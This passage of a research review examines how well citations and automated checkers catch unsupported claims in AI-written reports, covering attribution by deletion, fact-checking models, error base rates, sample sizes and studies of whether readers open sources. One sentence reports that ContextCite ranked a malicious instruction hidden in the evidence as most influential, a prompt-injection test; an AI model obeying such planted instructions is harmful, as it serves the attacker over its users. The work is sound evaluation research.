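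Both averages are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the checker also failed to detect support where it existed. It may have responded more to the general subject of a passage than to the date. The experiment shows that these small checkers can miss an altered date, but it doesn't test the structural argument. Testing that would require passages that agree with the model's memory.

### Estimating influence by removal

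*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it. Suppose a model misreads the budget table and writes that the actual price was $50. No row supports this claim, but a contributive method should point to the budget row the model misread.

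Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate this influence by deleting parts of the evidence:

1. Software divides the evidence into sentences.
2. It deletes a random selection of them and calculates the probability *p* that the model would still write the same statement. It repeats this at least 32 times with different selections.
3. It converts each *p* to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula.
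4. It fits the formula below, where *v* is 1 if a sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight *w* is the sentence's estimated influence.

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. This is why, in one example, 32 deletions were enough for a 98-sentence text.

Suppose the model writes "The price was $52" with a probability of 0.95 when the row of actual sales is present and 0.05 when it's missing. The row's weight is log(0.95 ÷ 0.05) − log(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 5.9. If the model had memorized the price during training, the probability might fall only to 0.93 without the row, for a weight of about 0.4. When a statement comes entirely from memory, every weight should be close to zero.

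Repeated evidence complicates this. Suppose a summary page also gives the $52, and either copy alone is enough. A method that deletes only one copy at a time would give both a weight of zero, because neither deletion has an effect. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it would divide the weight between them, giving each about 2.9. Neither result shows which copy the model used.

Copies are common in company reports. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found them for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. They also hid evidence from four models that had answered correctly. When they hid only the location that the benchmark listed as the evidence, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they hid every copy they had found. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest figure in both cases. It may have remembered some answers, inferred them, or found copies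 that the researchers had missed.

Other measures of influence also have problems. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that scores based on attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, spread credit over repeated passages. Removal methods that treat the question as one of the sources can give the question most of the credit, because deleting it disrupts any answer.

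ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions well. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the evidence, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But when Abbas and colleagues used it to distinguish claims drawn from the model's parameters from claims drawn from its context, it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. They suggest that deleting a passage reduces support for a value but doesn't force the model to choose between that value and another.

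The amount of computation is another obstacle. At 32 to 256 runs per statement, checking a report with 40 figures would take 1,280 to 10,240 runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce computation by approximating the effect of deleting one source at a time, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention to predict the effect of deletions. ContextCite also needs the model's token probabilities, which a closed model may not provide.

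### Why flagging claims did not pay

The best signals in Abbas and colleagues' comparison measure the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. If the passages barely change these probabilities, the model could probably have produced the value without them. These signals had an average AUROC of about 0.79.

But a model may take a value from the passage even when it could have produced it from memory. Among the claims that Qwen2.5 7B could produce without passages, 13.2% were parametric, compared with 2.9% of the others. Prior knowledge is therefore a useful clue, but most claims in the first group were still contextual. Within the first group, the AUROC fell to 0.651. In practice, a detector also wouldn't be given the value to examine. When it had to scan every number in the answer, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

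Whether to warn readers about suspicious claims depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a false warning costs 1 and a missed parametric claim costs *c*. If a share *P* of the warnings is right, the average gain per warning is

P × c − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

Warnings are worthwhile only if *P* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). If leaving a false impression uncorrected is as bad as casting doubt on a sound citation, more than half of the warnings must be right. The best result was 45%, so 100 warnings would correct 45 false impressions and cast doubt on 55 sound citations.

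If an auditor considers a missed claim three times as bad as an unnecessary check, the threshold falls to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of missed claims and unnecessary checks by 32% for Qwen2.5 14B, but it still produced no reduction for three of the six models.

### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to cite. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a relevant sentence, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop:

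effect = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

An effect of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that they did nothing.

No single component controls citation. Disrupting one attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens, could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. An important early signal was a match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may be a process that runs alongside answering and uses its own shortcuts.

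Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which supports Van Dort and Heuss's suggestion. Such a shortcut might also explain why planted words attract citations. But their experiment covered one model, with short questions and one document at a time, and they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

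*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar gap in some English-Hindi chat models. The models learned to put citation numbers in suitable places, but tests that removed the source found no sign that their claims depended on it.

Memory and reading don't seem to leave clearly different traces inside a model. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured activity in two Llama models as they wrote citation numbers. They expected attention to reflect reading and the feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model has learned, to reflect recall. Correct citations showed more activity in the feed-forward layers than incorrect ones, so strong recall alone is not a sign of a bad citation. A citation counted as correct if the source supported the claim, which doesn't show that the model used the source. Their best detector of incorrect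 citations had an AUROC of 0.737, and only about a third of the citations it flagged in the larger model were wrong.

### When the origin matters

Where a claim came from matters little when a reader can easily check the cited source, as with the 8% in the budget sentence. A sales record is evidence of the price however the model arrived at its sentence. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce.

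A statement's origin does matter when the sources disagree. Suppose four market reports put growth at 3% and a fifth puts it at 5%. A model that learned the 5% figure in training may give that figure and cite only the fifth report. The citation is correct, but the answer leaves out the four reports that disagree.

Where a statement came from also matters when the data have just changed. If a well-known company restates last year's revenue, a model may have learned the old figure in training and repeat it beside a citation to the new accounts. Restated figures are often close to the originals, so the test with small changes is the most relevant, though its rates of 4.6% and 8.5% come from small models and general-knowledge questions. Data references avoid the problem for figures, but not for explanations of why revenue changed.

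An auditor may need to show that a report came from approved documents. A log can show which passages the model received, but not which ones it used. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting models cite "model memory" as a source. That would help if the labels were accurate, but a model that chooses citations by matching words may be just as unreliable when it cites its own memory.

A company can test its system by substitution without access to the model's internals. It copies its documents, changes some values by plausible amounts, and generates the report again. It has to change each value everywhere it appears, including in titles, charts and summaries, and recalculate any totals that depend on it. If the report still gives an old figure, either the figure came from the model's memory or someone missed a place where it appeared.

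## Which checks detect an unsupported claim?

Changing values in the evidence shows whether a report depends on that evidence, but a company can't do this for every report it issues. For routine use, it needs checks that run on the finished text. Five kinds are common, and they give different results on the budget sentence: "Revenue came in 4.5% under budget at $478,400 because a competitor's launch cut unit sales by 8%; higher prices recovered $18,400."

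| Check | The wrong 4.5% | The correct 8% and $18,400 | The competitor's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match numbers to the table | Flagged | Both wrongly flagged | Missed |
| Recalculate derived figures | Flagged, if the tolerance is tight | Accepted | Missed |
| Test each claim for entailment | May be missed | May be wrongly flagged | Usually flagged |
| Ask a model to judge | Flagged, if the model does the division | Usually accepted | Usually flagged |
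| Compare repeated outputs | Flagged only if it varies | Wrongly flagged if they vary | Flagged only if it varies |

### Matching numbers

The simplest check extracts each number from the text and looks for it in the evidence. Of the four numbers in the sentence, only $478,400 appears in the budget table, so the check flags the other three, although two of them are correct. It misses the claim about the competitor because that claim contains no number.

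Adding calculated figures to the evidence removes the two false flags. Developers usually allow some tolerance as well, since 4.3% is an acceptable way to write 4.32%. In their study of claim-locked reporting, Fan and colleagues allowed a relative difference of 5%, which lets the wrong figure through:

|4.5 − 4.32| ÷ 4.32 ≈ 0.042, which is less than 0.05

With a 5% tolerance, any stated shortfall from 4.11% to 4.53% would pass. "Revenue was $500,000" would also pass, because that is the budgeted figure and it is only 4.5% higher than actual revenue. The check can therefore miss the entire shortfall that the report is meant to explain. Rounding only the stored figure and requiring an exact match is safer.

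A number can also match the evidence by accident. "Unit sales fell by 50" would pass because the table contains a price of $50, and such coincidences are more likely in longer evidence. Li and Liu acknowledge this weakness in their own detector and add that pattern matching can miss claims about quantity that contain no number, such as "maintained stable debt".

Correct numbers can also fail a check if the text and the source write them differently. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that even checkers built on neural networks have trouble with equivalent forms of a number, and that adding symbolic rules fixes this. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker in *GauntletScore* that combines three models with a few fixed rules. In their test, the rule that compares numbers rejected 136 claims, only 29 of which were unsupported.

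### Recalculating the figures

Software can reliably catch the 4.5% error if a developer has given it the formula, (500,000 − 478,400) ÷ 500,000. It can confirm the 8% in the same way, and the $18,400 if the formula and the text use the same convention. A checker that applied the price rise to the budgeted volume would calculate $20,000 and flag the correct $18,400 as an error.

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how well this approach works on real accounts. Panda made 1,942 altered versions of the financial statements of 43 large American companies, each with one figure changed by between 0.5% and 20%. Software then tested 15 relationships that should hold, such as that assets equal liabilities plus equity.

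| Tolerance | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 38.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 0% |

At the tightest tolerance, detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure, and hardly at all on the size of the error. The software found every mismatch between two statements, but only 14% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year.

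With more rules, covering 30 relationships, the software found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. Some of the extra rules wrongly assumed that the data listed every item in a total. For example, the data listed capital expenditure but not acquisitions, though cash spent on investing includes both.

A company checking its own budget report has an advantage over Panda's software because it has all the underlying items and can write a formula for every figure it publishes. But a formula can't check whether a competitor launched anything.

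### Testing claims for entailment

Software has to interpret words to check the competitor claim. One method is to split the sentence into its eight claims and have an entailment model estimate whether the table supports each one. "A competitor launched a product" and "the launch reduced unit sales" should both fail. The percentages are harder to check because these models learn from examples of language and don't calculate. A model might accept 4.5% because it is plausible, or reject 8% because the table doesn't contain it.

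Splitting a text into pieces and checking each one helps when a mostly accurate text has one wrong detail. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, their piece-by-piece checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. But the checker also rejected more supported claims. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same component model. Many of the wrongly rejected claims that Hobbs and Hinson sampled were fair paraphrases or lacked only a trivial detail.

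Rewording a claim can change a check's result even when the meaning stays the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used a model to paraphrase and simplify summaries while preserving their facts, and the summaries' consistency scores still shifted.

FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into small facts and gives the share that the source supports. Fan and colleagues found two serious failures when they applied it to reports of clinical trials:

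- In one trial, the measured quantity decreased. A freely written report reversed the result but reused numbers from the evidence, and it scored 1.00, the maximum.
- In another, the quantity increased from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report stated this correctly but scored 0.00, because the direction showed only in the contrast between the numbers and not in words that matched the evidence.

Reversing a result is one of the worst mistakes in a trial report. A team that used FActScore to choose between these reports would have published the one with the reversed result instead of the correct one.

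### Asking a model to judge

A general language model can interpret the words and do the division. Given the table and the budget sentence, a strong model would probably flag both the 4.5% and the competitor, but it may also flag correct statements.

Panda gave 14 language models 105 sets of accounts, 62 with a planted error and 43 clean, along with a list of relationships to check. These are the results for seven of them:

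| Model | Errors found | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts. A model that flags everything finds every error, so the detection rates in the first column mean little without the false-alarm rates in the second.

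Most of the false alarms started from correct arithmetic. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified accounts didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real but harmless discrepancies of this sort.

The prompt probably made this worse, because its checklist included simplified sums that hold only if every item is listed. Panda wrote another prompt that warns about missing items but has not yet compared the models on it. So the results show that a reasonable-looking prompt can make a strong model useless as a checker, but not that GPT-5.5 is a poor checker in general. *C2-Faith* (2026) found a similar tendency in a different task, where three models flagged 40–55% of flawless chains of reasoning as containing an error.

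Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result may also overstate how well it detects errors. A planted error of 0.5% turns $532 million into $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out among whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted errors to match the rest of the accounts, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of them, again with no false alarms. Because the test had only 43 clean sets, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%.

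#### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

Many tests score checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The average can hide large differences. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and write no text. On 2,675 answers based on supplied documents, the general model gpt-6-sol and the decision model pplx both scored 82.7%.

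| Model | Answers with unsupported content missed | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% |

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found another such tie on 495 claims. The decision model Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much to run, so a buyer who looked only at the overall scores would see no reason to pay for it.

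Model judges also tend to miss claims that the source doesn't contain, such as the competitor's launch, more often than claims that it contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 9.6% of the claims that a decision didn't contain and 1.2% of those that it contradicted.

Causal links may also make unsupported claims harder to detect. In *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-4o correctly classified 90% of semantic errors but only 51% of discourse errors, which concern how statements connect. It may have detected some of the remaining discourse errors but assigned them the wrong type. A checker trained for the task correctly classified over 90% of both types, so the weakness is not inherent to such models.

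### The best scores so far

The main public benchmark for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact. It combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, and its test set has 29,320 claims. In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson reported that their checker had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best published model, nimble-v4-max. It accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they have released its verdicts so that others can verify the score.

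Progress has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) listed Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model, at 77.6% in October 2025, so the best score has risen by at most two points in a year. The benchmark may be part of the reason. The leading systems all score between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, one of its datasets, possibly because some of the human labels are wrong or the question has no clear answer.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a newer test with much longer documents, TRIVIA+, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They conclude that detectors still have a lot of room to improve, and that asking a language model for a verdict works about as well as more specialised methods. They also found that errors in the labels make detection worse.

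Both benchmarks consist mainly of prose, so a checker's score on them is a rough guide to how well it would check the claim about the competitor's launch, but a poor guide to how well it would check the 4.5% figure.

### Comparing repeated outputs

The last kind of check needs no evidence at all. Software asks the model for the same text several times, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. One common measure is semantic entropy. Software groups the outputs by meaning and calculates

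−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of outputs in one group. If seven of ten outputs put the shortfall at 4.5% and three at 4.32%, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten say 4.5%, it is 0, the same as if all ten were right.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, tried to cover this blind spot by adding a second signal, the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. A model may repeat a wrong figure every time but with low confidence. They tested 13 methods on seven datasets, one of which consisted of fictional financial texts designed to provoke ten types of error in summaries. The examples here apply those types to the budget:

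| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | "The competitor sold 9,200 units" |
| Numerical error | "Revenue was 4.5% under budget" |
| Negation flip | "Unit sales did not miss the budget" |
| Temporal confusion | "Sales fell from 10,000 units last quarter to 9,200" |
| Causal fabrication | "A competitor's launch cut unit sales" |
| Unsupported inference | "Demand is weakening" |
| Detail fabrication | "The launch took place in May" |
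| Merged claims | "Sales of 10,000 units brought in $478,400" |
| Omitted qualifier | "The launch cost 500 units", when the evidence gives a rough estimate |
| Over-generalisation | "Prices rose across the market", when the evidence covers one company |

Only the numerical error contains a number that the evidence lacks. A number-matching check would pass the other nine.

Comparing repeated outputs did no better on these texts. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the summaries fell into a single group, so the entropy was 0. Either the model had made the same mistake each time, or the method had grouped summaries with different figures together because the rest of their wording was so similar. For a report, comparing the numbers directly would make more sense.

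Combining the signals helped elsewhere. A classifier trained on both signals was best or joint best in 11 of 26 pairings of a model with a dataset. But on the financial summaries, its AUROC for GPT-5.4 was between 0.52 and 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best method there reached 0.75. The labels on this dataset are also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, one verdict of hallucination was enough to label it hallucinated, and no person checked the labels.

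SelfCheckGPT, another measure based on repeated outputs, ranked the methods very differently from FActScore when Fan and colleagues applied both to reports on the same 30 trials. The last column gives the share of reports that human reviewers judged to have reversed the result.

| Method | FActScore | SelfCheckGPT | Results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 0.835 | 0.831 | 12.0% |
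| Model must cite evidence blocks | 0.855 | 0.796 | 5.6% |
| Template whose slots the model fills | 0.770 | 0.812 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 0.552 | 0.974 | 0.0% |

FActScore ranked the only method without reversals last. SelfCheckGPT ranked it first, but only because claim-locked reports hardly vary, so it would have done the same if the ledger had been wrong. SelfCheckGPT also gave the lowest score to the method with the second-fewest reversals. Neither score can replace checking the direction of each result.

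### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and a checker has 90% sensitivity (it catches 90% of wrong figures) and 95% specificity (it accepts 95% of right ones). It flags

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 wrong figures
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 right figures

That makes about 59 flags, of which 9, or 15%, are correct. The checker also misses one error.

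The measured rates of real checkers give similar results. The table applies them to 1,000 items, 10 of them wrong. It is only an illustration, because the rates come from prose rather than figures, and Liu and colleagues judged whole answers.

| Checker | Errors caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| GauntletScore | 8 | 179 | 4% |
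| gpt-6-sol | 9 | 285 | 3% |
| pplx | 7 | 32 | 18% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many errors there are. If 100 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, the checker in the top row would raise 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct. When a team switches to a model that makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags will therefore be correct, even though the checker hasn't changed. Likewise, a checker that did well in a test where half of the claims were unsupported may do worse in use if fewer claims are unsupported there.

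Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the flagged figures are handled. A person who spends half a minute on each of the 59 flags will finish in about 30 minutes and find nine of the ten errors, while checking all 1,000 figures would take over eight hours. This is worthwhile as long as the reviewer stays careful through 50 false alarms. If software deletes every flagged figure automatically, it removes 50 correct figures along with the nine wrong ones.

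Requiring two checkers to agree removes many false alarms. If two checkers with these rates made independent mistakes, both would flag 8.1 of the wrong figures and only 2.5 of the right ones. But two language models often misjudge the same claim, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Hobbs and Hinson's checker counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but it caught fewer unsupported ones.

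Recalculation is a better check for figures. With the right formula and a tight tolerance, it raises almost no false alarms, so nearly every flag is worth reading even if errors are rare. The model judge can be left to check only the remaining claims, such as causes, comparisons and descriptions. A budget report has far fewer of these than figures. Invented causes are also probably more common than wrong figures once software does the arithmetic, which makes the judge's flags more likely to be right.

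### Testing the whole system

Even with a good checker, a report can be wrong, because the data feed, the model, the software that fills in figures and the checker itself can each fail. A company needs to test them together, on its own documents. Several kinds of test are useful because each exposes a different failure.

#### Planted errors

One way to test a checker is to plant errors in finished reports and count how many it catches. The errors should vary in size and include altered numbers, invented causes, swapped time periods and missing qualifiers. The test also needs plenty of text without errors, because otherwise a checker that flags everything would get a perfect score.

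Planted errors can be too easy to find, as with Panda's unrounded decimals. In *Symbolic Augmentation*, a model rewrote summaries to include specific errors in their numbers, but in 116 of the benchmark's 1,500 items it also added an unsupported superlative, cause or claim of significance. A checker could flag such a sentence without detecting the wrong number, so a person should read each planted error before the test. Planted errors can also be impossible to find. Panda excluded 119 altered accounts because the line with the changed figure was not in the models' input.

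If a checker catches 90 of 100 planted errors, its true sensitivity for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test doesn't measure how often the system makes such errors in normal use.

#### Deleted fields

To test abstention, the company removes a value and asks for the report anyway. The model passes if it reports the figure as missing. Pawar and colleagues tested abstention by giving models 30 sets of five questions about long documents. The fifth question in each set had no answer in the document. One of these was about the number of employees in Asia at the end of 2025, but the filing covered 2023.

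A tester who deletes a value also has to delete every value from which it can be calculated. If the tester removes the 9,200 units from the budget table but leaves revenue and price, a model can correctly work out that $478,400 ÷ $52 = 9,200, and the test would count that correct answer as a failure. The tester should also run the complete table, so that a system can't pass by always declining to answer.

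Causes need no deletion. The budget table already lacks one, so asking why unit sales fell is a test in itself.

#### Altered well-known values

The tests should also include evidence in which a figure for a well-known company, such as last year's revenue, has been slightly altered. This shows whether the report takes the figure from the evidence or from the model's memory. A report passes if it gives the altered figure, whether or not it also notes the conflict.

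#### Repeated runs

Running the system many times on the same evidence shows how much its output varies. Setting the model to choose the most probable token each time reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Using a public set of brain scans, Fan and colleagues compared the numbers in different versions of the same report. The overlap was 46% when the model wrote freely, 62% with a template and 98% with claim-locking. Having a model revise its draft after a check increased the variation in their main comparison, because the revision added new material. The test should therefore use the final text.

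A few runs aren't enough to find occasional errors. An error that occurs in one run out of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten runs. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

#### Human labels

All of these tests need someone to decide what counts as an error, and people disagree. Two reviewers should therefore label at least part of the sample independently. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

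κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues asked a second reviewer to label 50 trial reports as keeping the result's direction, reversing it or leaving it unclear. The two reviewers agreed on 98% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.97. That agreement is excellent, but judging direction is simpler than judging whether a cause has enough support.

Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 figures and each marks 10 as wrong, but only five appear on both lists. They still agree on 99% of the figures, because both accepted 985 others. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is only 0.49. A third person can settle the ten disagreements about figures by going back to the evidence. If reviewers disagree about causes, the company may never have defined what evidence a causal claim needs.

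Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more as the system improves. If 1% of figures are wrong and a reviewer marks 1% of the correct ones as wrong, about half of the reported errors will be false. Someone should confirm each reported error before counting it.

### How many figures to check

Suppose a team checks *n* independent figures and finds no errors. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

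(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives roughly *p* = 3 ÷ *n*. With 300 figures, the error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a third of reports with 40 figures would contain an error.

For 95% of such reports to be free of errors, at most 0.13% of their figures can be wrong. Showing that the system meets this target requires checking about 2,300 figures and finding no errors.

| Share of 40-figure reports to be free of error | Highest error rate per figure | Figures to check, with no errors |
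|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.26% | 1,100 |
| 95% | 0.13% | 2,300 |
| 99% | 0.025% | 11,900 |

Checking 2,300 figures at half a minute each takes about 19 hours. The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% meets the 95% target, yet it has a 90% chance of producing at least one error in 2,300 figures. If the team wants to allow for one error, it has to check about 3,700 figures. It should decide this before the test starts, because a single error is tempting to explain away afterwards.

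The figures checked must also be independent, and figures in a company's reports often aren't. If software fills in 40 figures from the same 40 formulas every month, checking 2,300 of them mostly repeats the same 40 tests. Similarly, taking 30 figures from each of ten runs on one table doesn't give 300 independent figures. A better sample includes figures from many tables, periods and departments, along with awkward cases such as restated accounts and negative values.

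Counting whole reports avoids part of the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how errors cluster within a report. If 59 independent reports contain no errors, at least 95% of all reports are probably error-free. This requires checking 2,360 figures, which is no more work than the other method.

The sample must come from all published figures. A team that reviews only flagged figures can count false alarms but not the errors the checker missed. If the team already reviews every flag, it should also check a random sample of unflagged figures. If 300 of those contain no error, up to 1% of unflagged figures could still be wrong, but the team would probably have found an error if the checker were missing a common type altogether.

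## Do readers use citations to catch errors?

Most readers don't open citations, so a company that checks only a sample of its figures can't rely on readers to catch the errors it misses. A citation can also raise readers' trust in an answer whether or not it supports the answer.

### How often people open a source

The best data come from web search. Google often places an AI-written summary with cited sources, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, and ended their browsing session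 in 26%, compared with 16%.

The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because it covers only the first three sources and only clicks made straight after the search. Many searches, such as those for a film's release date, also matter too little to need checking. But people don't check much even when their task is to judge accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The rates of checking references were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and about 12% for clicking.

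Readers may also click citations for reasons other than checking a claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, a tool that writes cited reports for researchers. Reports that a language model rated as high quality had an average click rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for low-quality ones. If readers clicked mainly because they suspected an error, the low-quality reports would probably have had the higher rate. Readers may instead have wanted to learn more about a subject that the report had made interesting.

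### What a citation does to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each type ten of their own questions into a website. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Different groups saw zero, one or five citations. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. Some people instead saw random pages, taken from the results for other participants' questions.

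Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in answers, but five citations raised it no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. Each citation appeared as a number, and the researchers counted it as checked if someone hovered over the number to see the web address. People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, and those who checked more tended to report less trust. When people had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

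Ding and colleagues assigned the citations at random, so the experiment can show that citations caused the higher trust. The evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests, though, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave ten. The experiment can't show that checking caused the lower trust, because people chose when to check. They may have checked because they already doubted an answer, as Ding and colleagues expected, or begun to doubt it when they saw an irrelevant address. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to make a random half of the participants open the citations.

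The experiment also can't show whether checking catches errors. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and readers can rarely tell from a web address alone whether the page supports an answer.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They showed 4,927 American adults AI Overviews, with or without reference links, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The links raised trust and willingness to share the answer about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Li and Aral also found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more links, whereas the people who checked citations in Ding's study trusted it less. The two studies used different measures, and some of the clicks may have come from interest in the subject.

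### Who checks

Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on their habits than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that got three of them wrong. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot answered a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress, the correct answer. People could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

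Yazan and colleagues found that 82 people consulted at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, while 63 never did for any of them. Participants were no more likely to consult such a page when the chatbot was wrong. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task could have influenced it.

The people who checked hardly used the chatbot's citations. Its links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited, partly because each question came with a web search button. Visiting more non-AI pages did not predict more correct answers. However, the experiment put web search at a disadvantage, because Yazan and colleagues had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading claims that were common in search results.

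Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to verify a chatbot's answers, but their results offer little support for this as a way to catch errors. People who used other AI tools answered more questions correctly, but the association was significant only when the chatbot was right. People were also no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did.

Half of the participants had a friendly version of the chatbot that used emojis and enthusiastic phrases, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did. Almost nobody mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they had decided whom to believe.

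### A document, a passage or an explanation

The results so far are about whether people look at a source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, studied what happens when they do. A model extracted five facts, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers then replaced some with plausible errors, so that on average 30% were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of a rare grouse had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The researchers changed this to a 35% rise in breeding success.

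The 162 participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw a second model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full document | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
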